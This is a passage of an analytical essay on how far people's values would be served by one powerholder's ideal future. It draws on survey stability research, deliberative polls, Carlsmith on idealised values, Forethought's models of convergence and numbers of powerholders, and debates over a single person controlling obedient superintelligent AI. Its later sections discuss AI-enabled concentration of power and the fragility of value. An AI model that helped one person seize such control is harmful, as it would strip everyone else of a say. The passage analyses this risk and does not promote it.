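
This makes value captured harder to measure, because the measure relies on gambles between a person's ideal future and extinction. The nurse might choose the ruler's future over a coin toss, but if asked what odds would make her indifferent, she might give a figure that implies she prefers the coin toss. Her answers could still show whether she would lose a little or nearly everything, but it would be unwise to read much into the difference between 40% and 60%.

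### What comes to mind

Political surveys have a similar problem. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions in January and June 1980. On relations with Russia and on government services, only 45–55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance (Zaller and Feldman 1992, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*). Studies that interviewed people more than twice suggest that most such changes are random rather than lasting changes of mind.

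The order of questions can affect answers even more. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether Russia should let American reporters in.

Zaller and Feldman explain this by supposing that most people hold several conflicting *considerations*, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue. People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and recent thoughts come to mind more easily. One teacher in their study strongly favoured more government spending because schools needed the money. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher may have believed both times that schools needed money and that government was too big.

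Suppose a woman has six reasons to say yes to a question and four to say no, and one of them comes to mind at random each time she is asked. She will say yes 60% of the time, and will give the same answer in two interviews 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If a thousand people were all like her, nearly half would change their answers between interviews, but about 600 would say yes each time. A national average can therefore be reliable even if individual answers aren't, as long as every country gets the same questions in the same order. A single remark by a likely ruler is much weaker evidence, because it is only one answer from one person.

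Zaller and Feldman found that answers were steadier among people who follow politics and on issues close to daily life. In a later essay, Zaller acknowledged that his model of public opinion overlooks some less conventional attitudes that are harder for political leaders to shape.

### How stable basic values are

Researchers test stability by asking the same people the same questions again and calculating a *test-retest correlation*. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the earlier answers don't help to predict the later ones. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports these correlations for Dutch adults who rated nine of Schwartz's ten values between 2008 and 2020:

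| Value | 2008 to 2009 | 2008 to 2020 | Second figure ÷ first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Universalism | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Benevolence | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Security | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Power | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Average of all nine | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The correlation is 0.53 after a year but drops only slightly over the next 11 years. If people's values had really changed as much in each gap between surveys as the first column suggests, the correlation after all six gaps would have been about 0.02. Most of the change from one survey to the next must therefore be noise around something that lasts. If we treat all of the first year's change as noise, the underlying values correlate at about 0.83 over 12 years. Power has the lowest correlations in the table, but by this estimate the desire for power lasts about as long as the other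 values, and the questions just measure it less well.

Values also become steadier with age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans from an average age of 21 in 1990 to their mid to late forties. For conservation values, which include security and tradition, the correlation between one survey and the next rose from 0.46 to 0.72. This makes the future values of a ruler of 54 easier to predict than those of a ruler of 21. Combining several values into a broad group also makes prediction easier, because some of the noise cancels out. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for four such groups, and almost no change in their averages.

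The survey method also affects how consistent people's answers are. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* describes tests given only minutes apart, too short a time for anyone's basic values to change. People answered more consistently when they picked the most and least important values from small sets than when they ranked a list.

But some changes in people's answers reflect real changes in their values. *The Structure of Value Change* brings together four studies that followed people over time. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise with it and conflicting ones tended to fall, a pattern that random errors wouldn't produce.

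Noise in individual answers makes people in the same country look more different than they are. It hardly affects a national average, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the between-country share of variation, r, is 0.10 for some value, and only 53% of the variation within countries is stable, as the Dutch figures suggest. The stable variation is then 0.10 between countries and 0.90 × 0.53 = 0.48 within them, which raises r to about 0.17. Nationality would matter more than the raw figures imply, but five-sixths of the lasting disagreement would still be between people in the same country. Accounting for response style and poor translation could instead lower r.

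Twin studies provide another reason to think people don't invent all their answers on the spot. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins agree more, genes probably play a part. In 2005 the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing estimated that genes account for about a third of the variation in political attitudes in a large sample of American twins. The method relies on the debatable assumption that families and friends don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their opinions. Genetic influence also doesn't show that people have thought their answers through, since gut reactions can be inherited too.

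Behaviour is a better check, because it can show whether a stated value affects what people do. Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz found in 2003 that people who valued tradition or stimulation were much more likely to behave accordingly. The link was weak for benevolence, conformity, security and achievement. One likely reason is that social pressure makes nearly everyone behave helpfully, whatever they privately value. A ruler who answered to no one would feel less of that pressure, so the future he chose might show how benevolent he is more clearly than his earlier behaviour did.

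### What a weekend of discussion changes

To get people to consider more than whatever first came to mind, Zaller and Feldman had some respondents talk through both sides of a question before answering it. About three-quarters of them showed some ambivalence, but their answers didn't become more stable. In eight of nine comparisons, the test-retest correlation was lower than among people who answered in the usual way. The design may explain part of this, because only the usual version made it easy for people with no opinion to drop out. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson in which people who listed reasons for an attitude then reported it less reliably, perhaps because feelings are harder to put into words than arguments.

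The *deliberative polls* of the American political scientist James Fishkin give people much more time. A random sample of people answer a set of questions, read balanced briefings, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts, and then answer the same questions again. In his note to Zaller's *La nature de l'opinion publique* (2001), Loïc Blondiaux observes that Fishkin and Zaller reach a similar view by different routes. Both think people keep forming their opinions as they learn things and talk to others.

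The best-known American deliberative poll, America in One Room, brought more than 500 voters to Texas for a long weekend in 2019. Beforehand, about 80% of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally. Afterwards, about 40% did. Democrats' support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. The two parties' voters ended up closer together on most of the questions that had divided them most.

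Outside the West, support for adding a second chamber of parliament fell from about 60% to about 30% during Mongolia's 2017 deliberative poll on its constitution. In the Chinese township of Zeguo in 2005, residents who discussed which public works to fund became keener on sewage treatment and less keen on showpiece projects.

These are large changes for a few days, but people don't always move closer together. Fishkin and his colleagues reviewed 21 deliberative polls and found that discussion groups didn't routinely become more alike or more extreme. The American organisers had deliberately picked questions on which the parties were far apart, so there was plenty of room for agreement to grow.

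Even where views converge, a weekend of discussion is weak evidence about where ideal reflection would lead. The participants discuss policies, so they may be changing their minds about what works rather than what is worth having. A Mongolian can turn against a second chamber after learning what it would cost without changing her ideals. Participants also come from one country, hear arguments selected by the organisers and are polite to one another. Forethought makes a more general point by comparing reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will have put them far apart.

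### Which improved self to ask

Philosophers sometimes say that what is valuable for you is whatever an improved version of you would value, and call that version's values your *idealised values*. The improved version might know every relevant fact, reason without mistakes and have unlimited time to think.

This works well for simple mistakes. If a boy wants his puppy to be happy but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing, a better-informed version of him would stop worrying about it. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that harder cases have no obvious answer. In one such case, a novel contains no false statements but turns nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist, and a generous woman learns that it would do the same to her. Whether her idealised values are selfish or generous depends on whether her improved self has read the novel. She would call the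 change brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say that the book had opened her eyes.

She can't settle the matter by collecting more facts, because she already knows exactly what the book would do to her. She could go by her present opinion of which books to trust, but that opinion may be confused or mistaken. Or she could let her improved self decide how to improve her, but then she needs to know which improved self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. The order in which she reads, travels and falls in love may also affect which values she ends up with, even if she eventually does all three.

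Carlsmith thinks almost any method of reflection would count some things as mistakes, such as torturing cats or spending a lifetime eating bricks, because hardly any improved version of a normal person would want to do them. Beyond such cases, he thinks people have to choose which of their possible selves to trust, and that the choice partly creates their values. The nurse may therefore have no single set of considered values. One way of reflecting might persuade her that a happy Earth is enough, while another might persuade her that every empty galaxy is a tragedy. Even if we knew everything about her, we could then give only a wide range for how much value she would get from the ruler's future.

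### Would everyone reach the same answer?

According to Forethought, a surprising number of people who read early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future. They expected that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable and then want to bring it about.

At least part of this is plausible. People have similar brains, nearly all of them dislike pain and love their children, and they rank Schwartz's values in much the same order. Many of their disagreements depend on false beliefs, or on errors of reasoning that they would admit if someone pointed them out. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove many of these mistakes. Such AI might even let each person run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points.

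Moorhouse and MacAskill, who wrote the essay, reply that shared psychology isn't precise enough. They imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians and want as much pleasure as possible after subtracting pain. The two still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The best experiences may be ones no human has ever had. People with more complex theories also have to decide whether beauty or nature matters for its own sake, how to weigh one good against another, and exactly how quickly returns diminish.

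Moorhouse and MacAskill call such choices *free parameters*. If there were 20 and two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently, they would agree on all 20 only 12% of the time. With a 99% chance on each, that rises to 82%. Real choices aren't independent, and someone who gets 19 right may create a future that is nearly as good. Still, two people can agree on a moral theory and want different things from every galaxy.

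Detailed agreement is more plausible if *moral realism* is true, meaning that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. Careful thinkers might then converge on moral truths as mathematicians converge on proofs. In one version of moral realism, we directly notice that pleasure is good when we feel it. If something like this is true, aliens and AI systems could reach the same conclusions as people. For that reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence among humans alone is less likely than either very broad convergence or almost none. That seems right for agreement on every detail, but a shared human psychology could still lead humans alone to rough agreement.

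A ruler would also have to act on what he learned. The truth might be strange or demanding, and people often avoid arguments that would require them to give something up, or accept the arguments and do nothing, as many do with appeals for charity. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer might suspect that after long moral reflection they would give the money to strangers, but would probably buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that most people today would either dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is good or find their reflective selves disturbingly alien.

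If the ruler did reflect and discovered the truth, other people might still dislike the future he created. The nurse could hate a future that she would have loved after a million years of thought. That future would contain little of what she values now but most of what she would value on reflection, so anyone estimating how well it matches her values has to say which of the two they are measuring.

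### Deciding which differences count

A sensible rule is to trust a difference between people in proportion to how well it holds up when they are interviewed again, when the question is reworded, when acting on their answer means giving something up, and when they learn a relevant new fact. Few surveys have tested any one difference in all four ways, so applying the rule takes some judgement.

By this rule, we should discount most of the answers about uploading, living forever and the rights of machines, because few people have thought about these subjects and their answers vary with how researchers describe them. We should also give little weight to national rankings on ideal happiness, since Germany and Indonesia swap places when the question changes. Disagreements about what chickens feel might shrink with better evidence. We don't yet know how far apart people are on these subjects, and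 discounting their answers gives us no reason to assume they agree.

Differences over religion deserve much more weight. People who pray every day or go to services every week have put time into it for years, and countries differ on this more than on almost anything else. Broad value priorities, especially among older people, and choices that cost real money also count. Attitudes to divorce and homosexuality are somewhere in between. These subjects are familiar and many people feel strongly about them, but whole countries have changed their minds about them within a few decades.

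The surveys may also have missed some differences. Two people who both want "a happy future for everyone" would look identical in the data. After reflection, one might want a trillion people leading varied lives, while the other might want as many copies as possible of the best experience. They have no reason to argue about this today, and they may not yet know which they would choose.

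## Estimating how much value others would get from one actor's ideal future

Suppose we knew what the ruler and the nurse would each value after long reflection. We could then stop comparing survey answers and calculate how much of her ideal she would get from his. Value captured is a ratio:

value captured by j = u_j(i's ideal) ÷ u_j(j's ideal)

Here i is the ruler, j is anyone else, and u_j scores every future by j's values, with an empty future at zero. If j is a nurse who scores her own ideal future at 50 and the ruler's at 5, the ruler's ideal gives her 10% of the value her own would.

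A person's figure cannot exceed 100%, because a future she scored higher than her ideal would itself be her ideal. There is no matching lower limit. The figure is negative for someone who would prefer an empty universe to the actor's ideal future, and it can reach −1,000% or worse if she thinks suffering matters much more than happiness.

To judge a ruler by everyone's values, we average the ratio over all people j. If we don't know who will rule, we also average over the possible rulers. Dividing each person's score by their own maximum gives everyone equal weight, whether they want a cottage or 20 billion galaxies. This is a moral choice that someone who thinks large ambitions deserve more weight would reject.

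The average also depends heavily on the people who lose most. If 99 people each get 50% of the value of their ideal future and one gets −5,000%, the average is −0.5%, slightly worse than extinction, even though nearly everyone does much better than that. Anyone who gives an average should also give the median and the share of people below zero.

### One ruler and two citizens

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A ruler and two citizens care about the same three goods but give them different weights:

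| | Wilderness | Towns | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruler | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Citizen A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Citizen B | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

The ruler has one unit of resources to divide. If everyone's values are linear, a person's score is the sum of each good's weight times the resources it receives. The ruler gets 0.5 from a unit of wilderness and less from anything else, so he funds only wilderness. Citizen A's score is then 0.3. It would have been 0.5 if everything had gone to towns, so she gets 60% of her best possible score. Citizen B gets 0.05 out of a possible 0.75, or about 7%.

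Now suppose value grows with the square root of resources, so that four times as much wilderness is only twice as good. The ruler does best by dividing resources in proportion to the squares of his weights, so he puts nearly two-thirds into wilderness, about a quarter into towns and a tenth into research. If we draw each person's weights as an arrow in three dimensions, value captured is the cosine of the angle between the citizen's arrow and the ruler's. For citizen A it is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.616 × 0.616), or about 89%, where 0.616 is the length of each arrow. For citizen B it is about 60%.

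Value could also be a product of factors, with each good raised to the power of its weight. A future without towns is then worth nothing to either citizen, however much wilderness it has. The ruler and the citizens may also differ in how their values respond to resources:

| Ruler's values | Citizens' values | A captures | B captures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Linear | 60% | 7% |
| Linear | Square root | 49% | 6% |
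| Linear | Product | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | Linear | 67% | 31% |
| Square root | Square root | 89% | 60% |
| Product | Product | 90% | 56% |

The weights are the same in every row, so a perfect survey of them would always measure the same distance between the ruler and citizen A. But the share of value she gets ranges from 0% to 90% across the rows, so survey distance alone isn't enough to estimate how much value people would get.

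In this example, the ruler's attitude to scale matters more than the citizens'. Citizen A's own diminishing returns don't help her if the ruler builds no towns at all. She does much better if he gets tired of wilderness and starts spending on other things.

### Small differences under extreme optimisation

Citizen B loses a lot because her weights are far from the ruler's. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* considers the more worrying possibility that even people who nearly agree with the ruler would lose almost everything.

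The idea that human value is *fragile* comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI. He thinks a powerful AI with a slightly wrong description of human value would create an almost worthless future. If the description left out boredom, for instance, the AI might replay one excellent experience forever. The reasoning is that two goals can agree in every familiar case, but the best outcome for one, chosen from an enormous range of possibilities, can still score poorly on the other.

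Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, and Yudkowsky counts both as ruined futures. Negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, think in similar ways to classical utilitarians and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, they might empty the universe, while classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss.

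Carlsmith thinks several steps of the argument are open to question, and he cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole ingredient of value. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but software that learns to draw faces almost never omits the nose. Two people raised among other people may likewise both care about avoiding boredom, but to different degrees.

The illustration with three goods supports Grace's objection. If a ruler weighted wilderness at 0.41 and towns at 0.39, and a citizen weighted them at 0.39 and 0.41, the citizen would still get 95% of the value of her own ideal future, even if values were linear and the ruler built no towns. Small differences in weights lose little value when there are only a few goods and both people value all of them.

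Small differences in values can cause larger losses when there are more options, but only under certain conditions. Imagine that the ruler and the nurse each rate every possible way of using a planet, that their ratings have a correlation of 0.9, and that he uses every planet in the way he rates highest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, and an average use is worth no more than an empty planet, she gets on average 90% of the value she would get from her own favorite use, however many options there are. Suppose instead that the logarithms of the ratings follow a bell curve with the same correlation, and that each standard deviation multiplies the value by ten. She then typically gets about a third if there are a million options, and about a fifth if there are a trillion. So the danger depends on how much better the best uses of a planet are than the merely good ones.

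### Whether great futures are a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably much more valuable than the others. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, they call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. On linear views, a mostly-great future has to use most of the available resources in a very specific way.

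Their evidence for the second condition includes reports of extreme experiences. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said he would trade ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy. Forethought doubts that either man would have made the trade. But in one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds built differently from ours might have much better experiences than these.

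This is weak evidence about what a planet could contain, since it relies on people's memories of how intense something felt. Forethought replies that being unsure whether some uses are vastly better is enough to make the expected differences vast. But the share of value captured depends on how we average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that, by the nurse's values, the ruler's favourite use is as good as her own, and a 10% chance that hers is a thousand times better. She captures 90% of the value if we calculate the ratio in each case and then average, but about 1% if we average the values first and then divide.

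Their other argument treats value as a product of several factors. In a toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 0.03, while the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. Real factors probably aren't independent, because a ruler who cares about people's health is likely to care about their freedom too. If all five always had the same value, the average product would be 0.17, which is much higher but still low.

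Diminishing returns don't always make a person easy to satisfy, either. Suppose the nurse thinks one happy solar system takes the future more than halfway to the most good there could be, and she counts suffering separately, on a scale of the same shape. One miserable solar system would then take away more than half the future's value for her, even if all the other systems among the ten billion trillion stars within reach were wonderful. She could still get most of what she values from a ruler who wasted space, but not from one who was careless about suffering. She would be much easier to satisfy if she subtracted suffering from happiness before applying any limit.

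MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he now puts it at 5–10%. The estimate covers all the ways the future might go, and he raised it partly because he hopes that people with different values will bargain. He would presumably give a lower figure for a future under one ruler, who would have nobody to bargain with.

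### Whether secure power improves a ruler

The optimistic case relies more on psychology. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% if one person controls superintelligent AI and can keep that control for as long as they like. The argument has four steps:

1. Most people wish others well more than they wish them harm.
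2. Rulers in the past did terrible things mainly because they feared rivals, wanted more wealth or didn't know what was happening.
3. A ruler with an unbeatable and honest AI has no rivals, has all the wealth he could want and can learn any fact by asking, so being generous costs him almost nothing.
4. Over decades or centuries of safety, he will listen to criticism, think about it and become a better person.

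Herd supports the second step by citing the treatment of serfs in imperial Russia, which he says was usually selfish but rarely sadistic. He admits that he learned everything he knows about the period by asking AI models. Another example is a Soviet official who promised to triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed, and killed himself. Honest advice might have prevented this.

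One critic of the essay calls this wishful thinking, arguing that a man who hurts people whenever it brings him a little pleasure or profit isn't good just because we can identify his motive. Herd replies that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could produce anything. That answers the worry about profit, but a ruler could still hurt people for pleasure.

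In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Herd debates the blogger cousin_it, who expects people to suffer more as the gap in power grows. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly. A ruler who didn't need people's labour might treat them no better. The early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land. If the ruler wanted company, he could create new beings he liked more. He might force religious or political ideas on everyone, and he would choose an AI that flattered him, as rulers have always chosen flattering advisers.

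Leopold is a good comparison because he ruled both the Belgians and the Congolese. But he also wanted the Congo's rubber, and American settlers wanted land, so neither case separates the effect of power from the effect of greed. A better argument from cousin_it is that rich societies still tolerate homelessness they could easily prevent. People with plenty of money don't reliably help others even when it would cost them little, and the modest share of their wealth that billionaires give away is further evidence of this.

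Hereditary rulers who grew up safe and rich may be a better comparison for a secure ruler. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), one commenter who had looked at such rulers thought that about half had ruled fairly well, while the rest had served the nobles around them and ignored ordinary people. Another reader was suspicious, because "the good king was misled by his advisers" is an old story that makes kings look better. Half is far below 90%, although none of these rulers had an honest superintelligent adviser.

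The fourth step of Herd's argument is the weakest. A critic in the debate doubts that a comfortable ruler would bother to improve himself, and compares him to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for. The ruler might also change himself in some other way first. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he asks his AI to make him wiser, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that he makes another request that permanently ends his interest in becoming wiser. The request for wisdom would come first only about 9% of the time. Herd replies that the average person's present values would be good enough, so the ruler wouldn't need to change. If so, the case for optimism doesn't need the claim that power improves people, but it also loses the main reason to expect a mediocre ruler to get better.

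Even if the 90–99% figure were right, it wouldn't measure how much value people capture. Herd calls an outcome good if the people living in it, and many of the most thoughtful people alive today, would approve of it on the whole. He accepts that people with strong religious commitments might recoil in horror. Countries differ more on religion than on most subjects, so this exception could cover a large part of humanity. A nurse with linear values could also approve of her life under the ruler while capturing almost none of the value possible by her own standards.

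The remaining risk is a truly horrible ruler, which Herd gives a 1–10% chance. Suppose the chance is 5%, and the nurse otherwise gets 90% of the value of her ideal future. If she thinks the horrible future is more than about 17 times as bad as her ideal is good, the gamble is worth less to her than extinction. Neither debater recommends taking the gamble if there is a better choice. Both would rather that nobody built such an AI yet, or that it followed good values instead of one person's orders.

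### What a cruel or indifferent ruler might want

Habryka (2026) argues in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that the world would probably turn out fairly well even under someone most people consider evil. CEV, or *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly means a person's considered values. Habryka thinks dictators do many of the worst things they do to stay in power, and would have no reason to do them once their power was secure. Most dictators have friends, love their families and find the same things beautiful as other people.

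Habryka also tries to rule out suffering on a vast scale. A ruler who wanted meat wouldn't need cows that can feel, because a factory could grow the meat without them. A ruler who hated someone might torture him forever, but one person's suffering would be very small compared with the happiness of a universe full of people. To outweigh that happiness, the ruler would have to create trillions of new victims, and Habryka thinks very few people would want that.

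Some readers of the post objected that many people enjoy having power over others and might want victims who really suffer. A selfish ruler might also have no interest in filling the universe. He could store nearly all its resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small court around him. The few people he terrorised would then no longer be a tiny minority of the population. Habryka answers that most people want children, and that their descendants would fill the universe in time. But a ruler may want two children without wanting a trillion descendants, and he could forbid other people from leaving Earth.

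Habryka compares the dictator's future with an empty one, or with one shaped by an AI that has inhuman values. A future that gives the nurse 1% of her ideal is easily better than either. Habryka says he would prefer a future based on his own values, so he isn't claiming that other people would get most of what they want.

### How the number of powerholders changes the estimate

All of these arguments are about one ruler. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks what would happen if more people shared control. Its main model divides powerholders into three types:

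- *Bodhisattvas* (a Buddhist word for people devoted to helping others) have the correct values and spend most of their resources on them. They want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings.
- *Rivals* also want as many resources as possible, but for something incompatible, such as empty space or copies of themselves.
- *Easygoers* have diminishing returns and care little about distant galaxies.

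To apply the model to the nurse, we can replace the "correct" values with her considered values, as long as they are linear.

The powerholders buy space at an auction. Easygoers compete for the Milky Way and the galaxies near it, which leaves the distant ones cheap. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals divide the distant galaxies equally, the future has B ÷ (B + R) of its possible value.

Let p be the share of people who are bodhisattvas, q the share who are rivals and N the number of powerholders. The chance that none of the N belongs to either type is (1 − p − q)^N, and the distant galaxies then achieve nothing. Otherwise the bodhisattvas get p ÷ (p + q) of them on average. The expected value is therefore:

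p ÷ (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

In this table, 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, and rivals are either equally common or a hundred times as common:

| Powerholders | Rivals are 1 in 10,000 | Rivals are 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1% |

The 9% for 1,000 powerholders is an average over very different outcomes. The group has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including a bodhisattva, who would usually get nearly all the distant galaxies. Otherwise, the figure is close to zero. With 100,000 powerholders, it is reliably close to 50%. When rivals are common, adding people soon stops raising the figure, because the rivals take nearly everything.

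Nobody knows p, the share of people whose values are good enough. Forethought guesses that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of those who would also start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these ranges puts p between 1 in a million and 1 in 4. If p is 1 in 4, a single ruler would achieve 25% of the possible value on average, so the case against having one ruler is strongest if good values are rare.

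The model also assumes that powerholders trade freely, that bodhisattvas and rivals are equally rich on average, and that nobody can wreck the future alone. The essay relaxes the last assumption by adding *destroyers*, any one of whom reduces the future's value to zero. If 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer, and bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, the expected value is 39% with 10,000 powerholders, 18% with 100,000 and almost nothing with a million. Forethought thinks it unlikely that one person could do so much damage, because others would probably see it coming.

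Two further arguments favour giving power to more people. Equals who disagree with a ruler might make him think more carefully than flatterers would. Having 10 to 100 people in power provides most of that benefit, although it could take about 10,000 to include someone who would investigate every rare value system for insights. A larger group can also fund goods that everyone values a little, such as the new civilisations that the man buying copies of himself never funded. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at a fraction m of a dollar spent on themselves. A deal to fund it then benefits everyone only if the group has at least 1/m people. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, so this benefit stops growing at about a million people.

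From this, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. Even a million would be only about one person in 8,000. The estimate leaves out fairness and the kinds of people who seize power illegally, both of which are reasons to spread power more widely. The author's best guess is higher than the models suggest.

These figures also depend on the assumption that any two powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random from the world, which wouldn't be true of a close-knit group. If 1,000 employees of one AI company took control and their values fell into ten distinct sets, they would count as about ten people in the model, and the expected value would fall from 9% to 0.1%.
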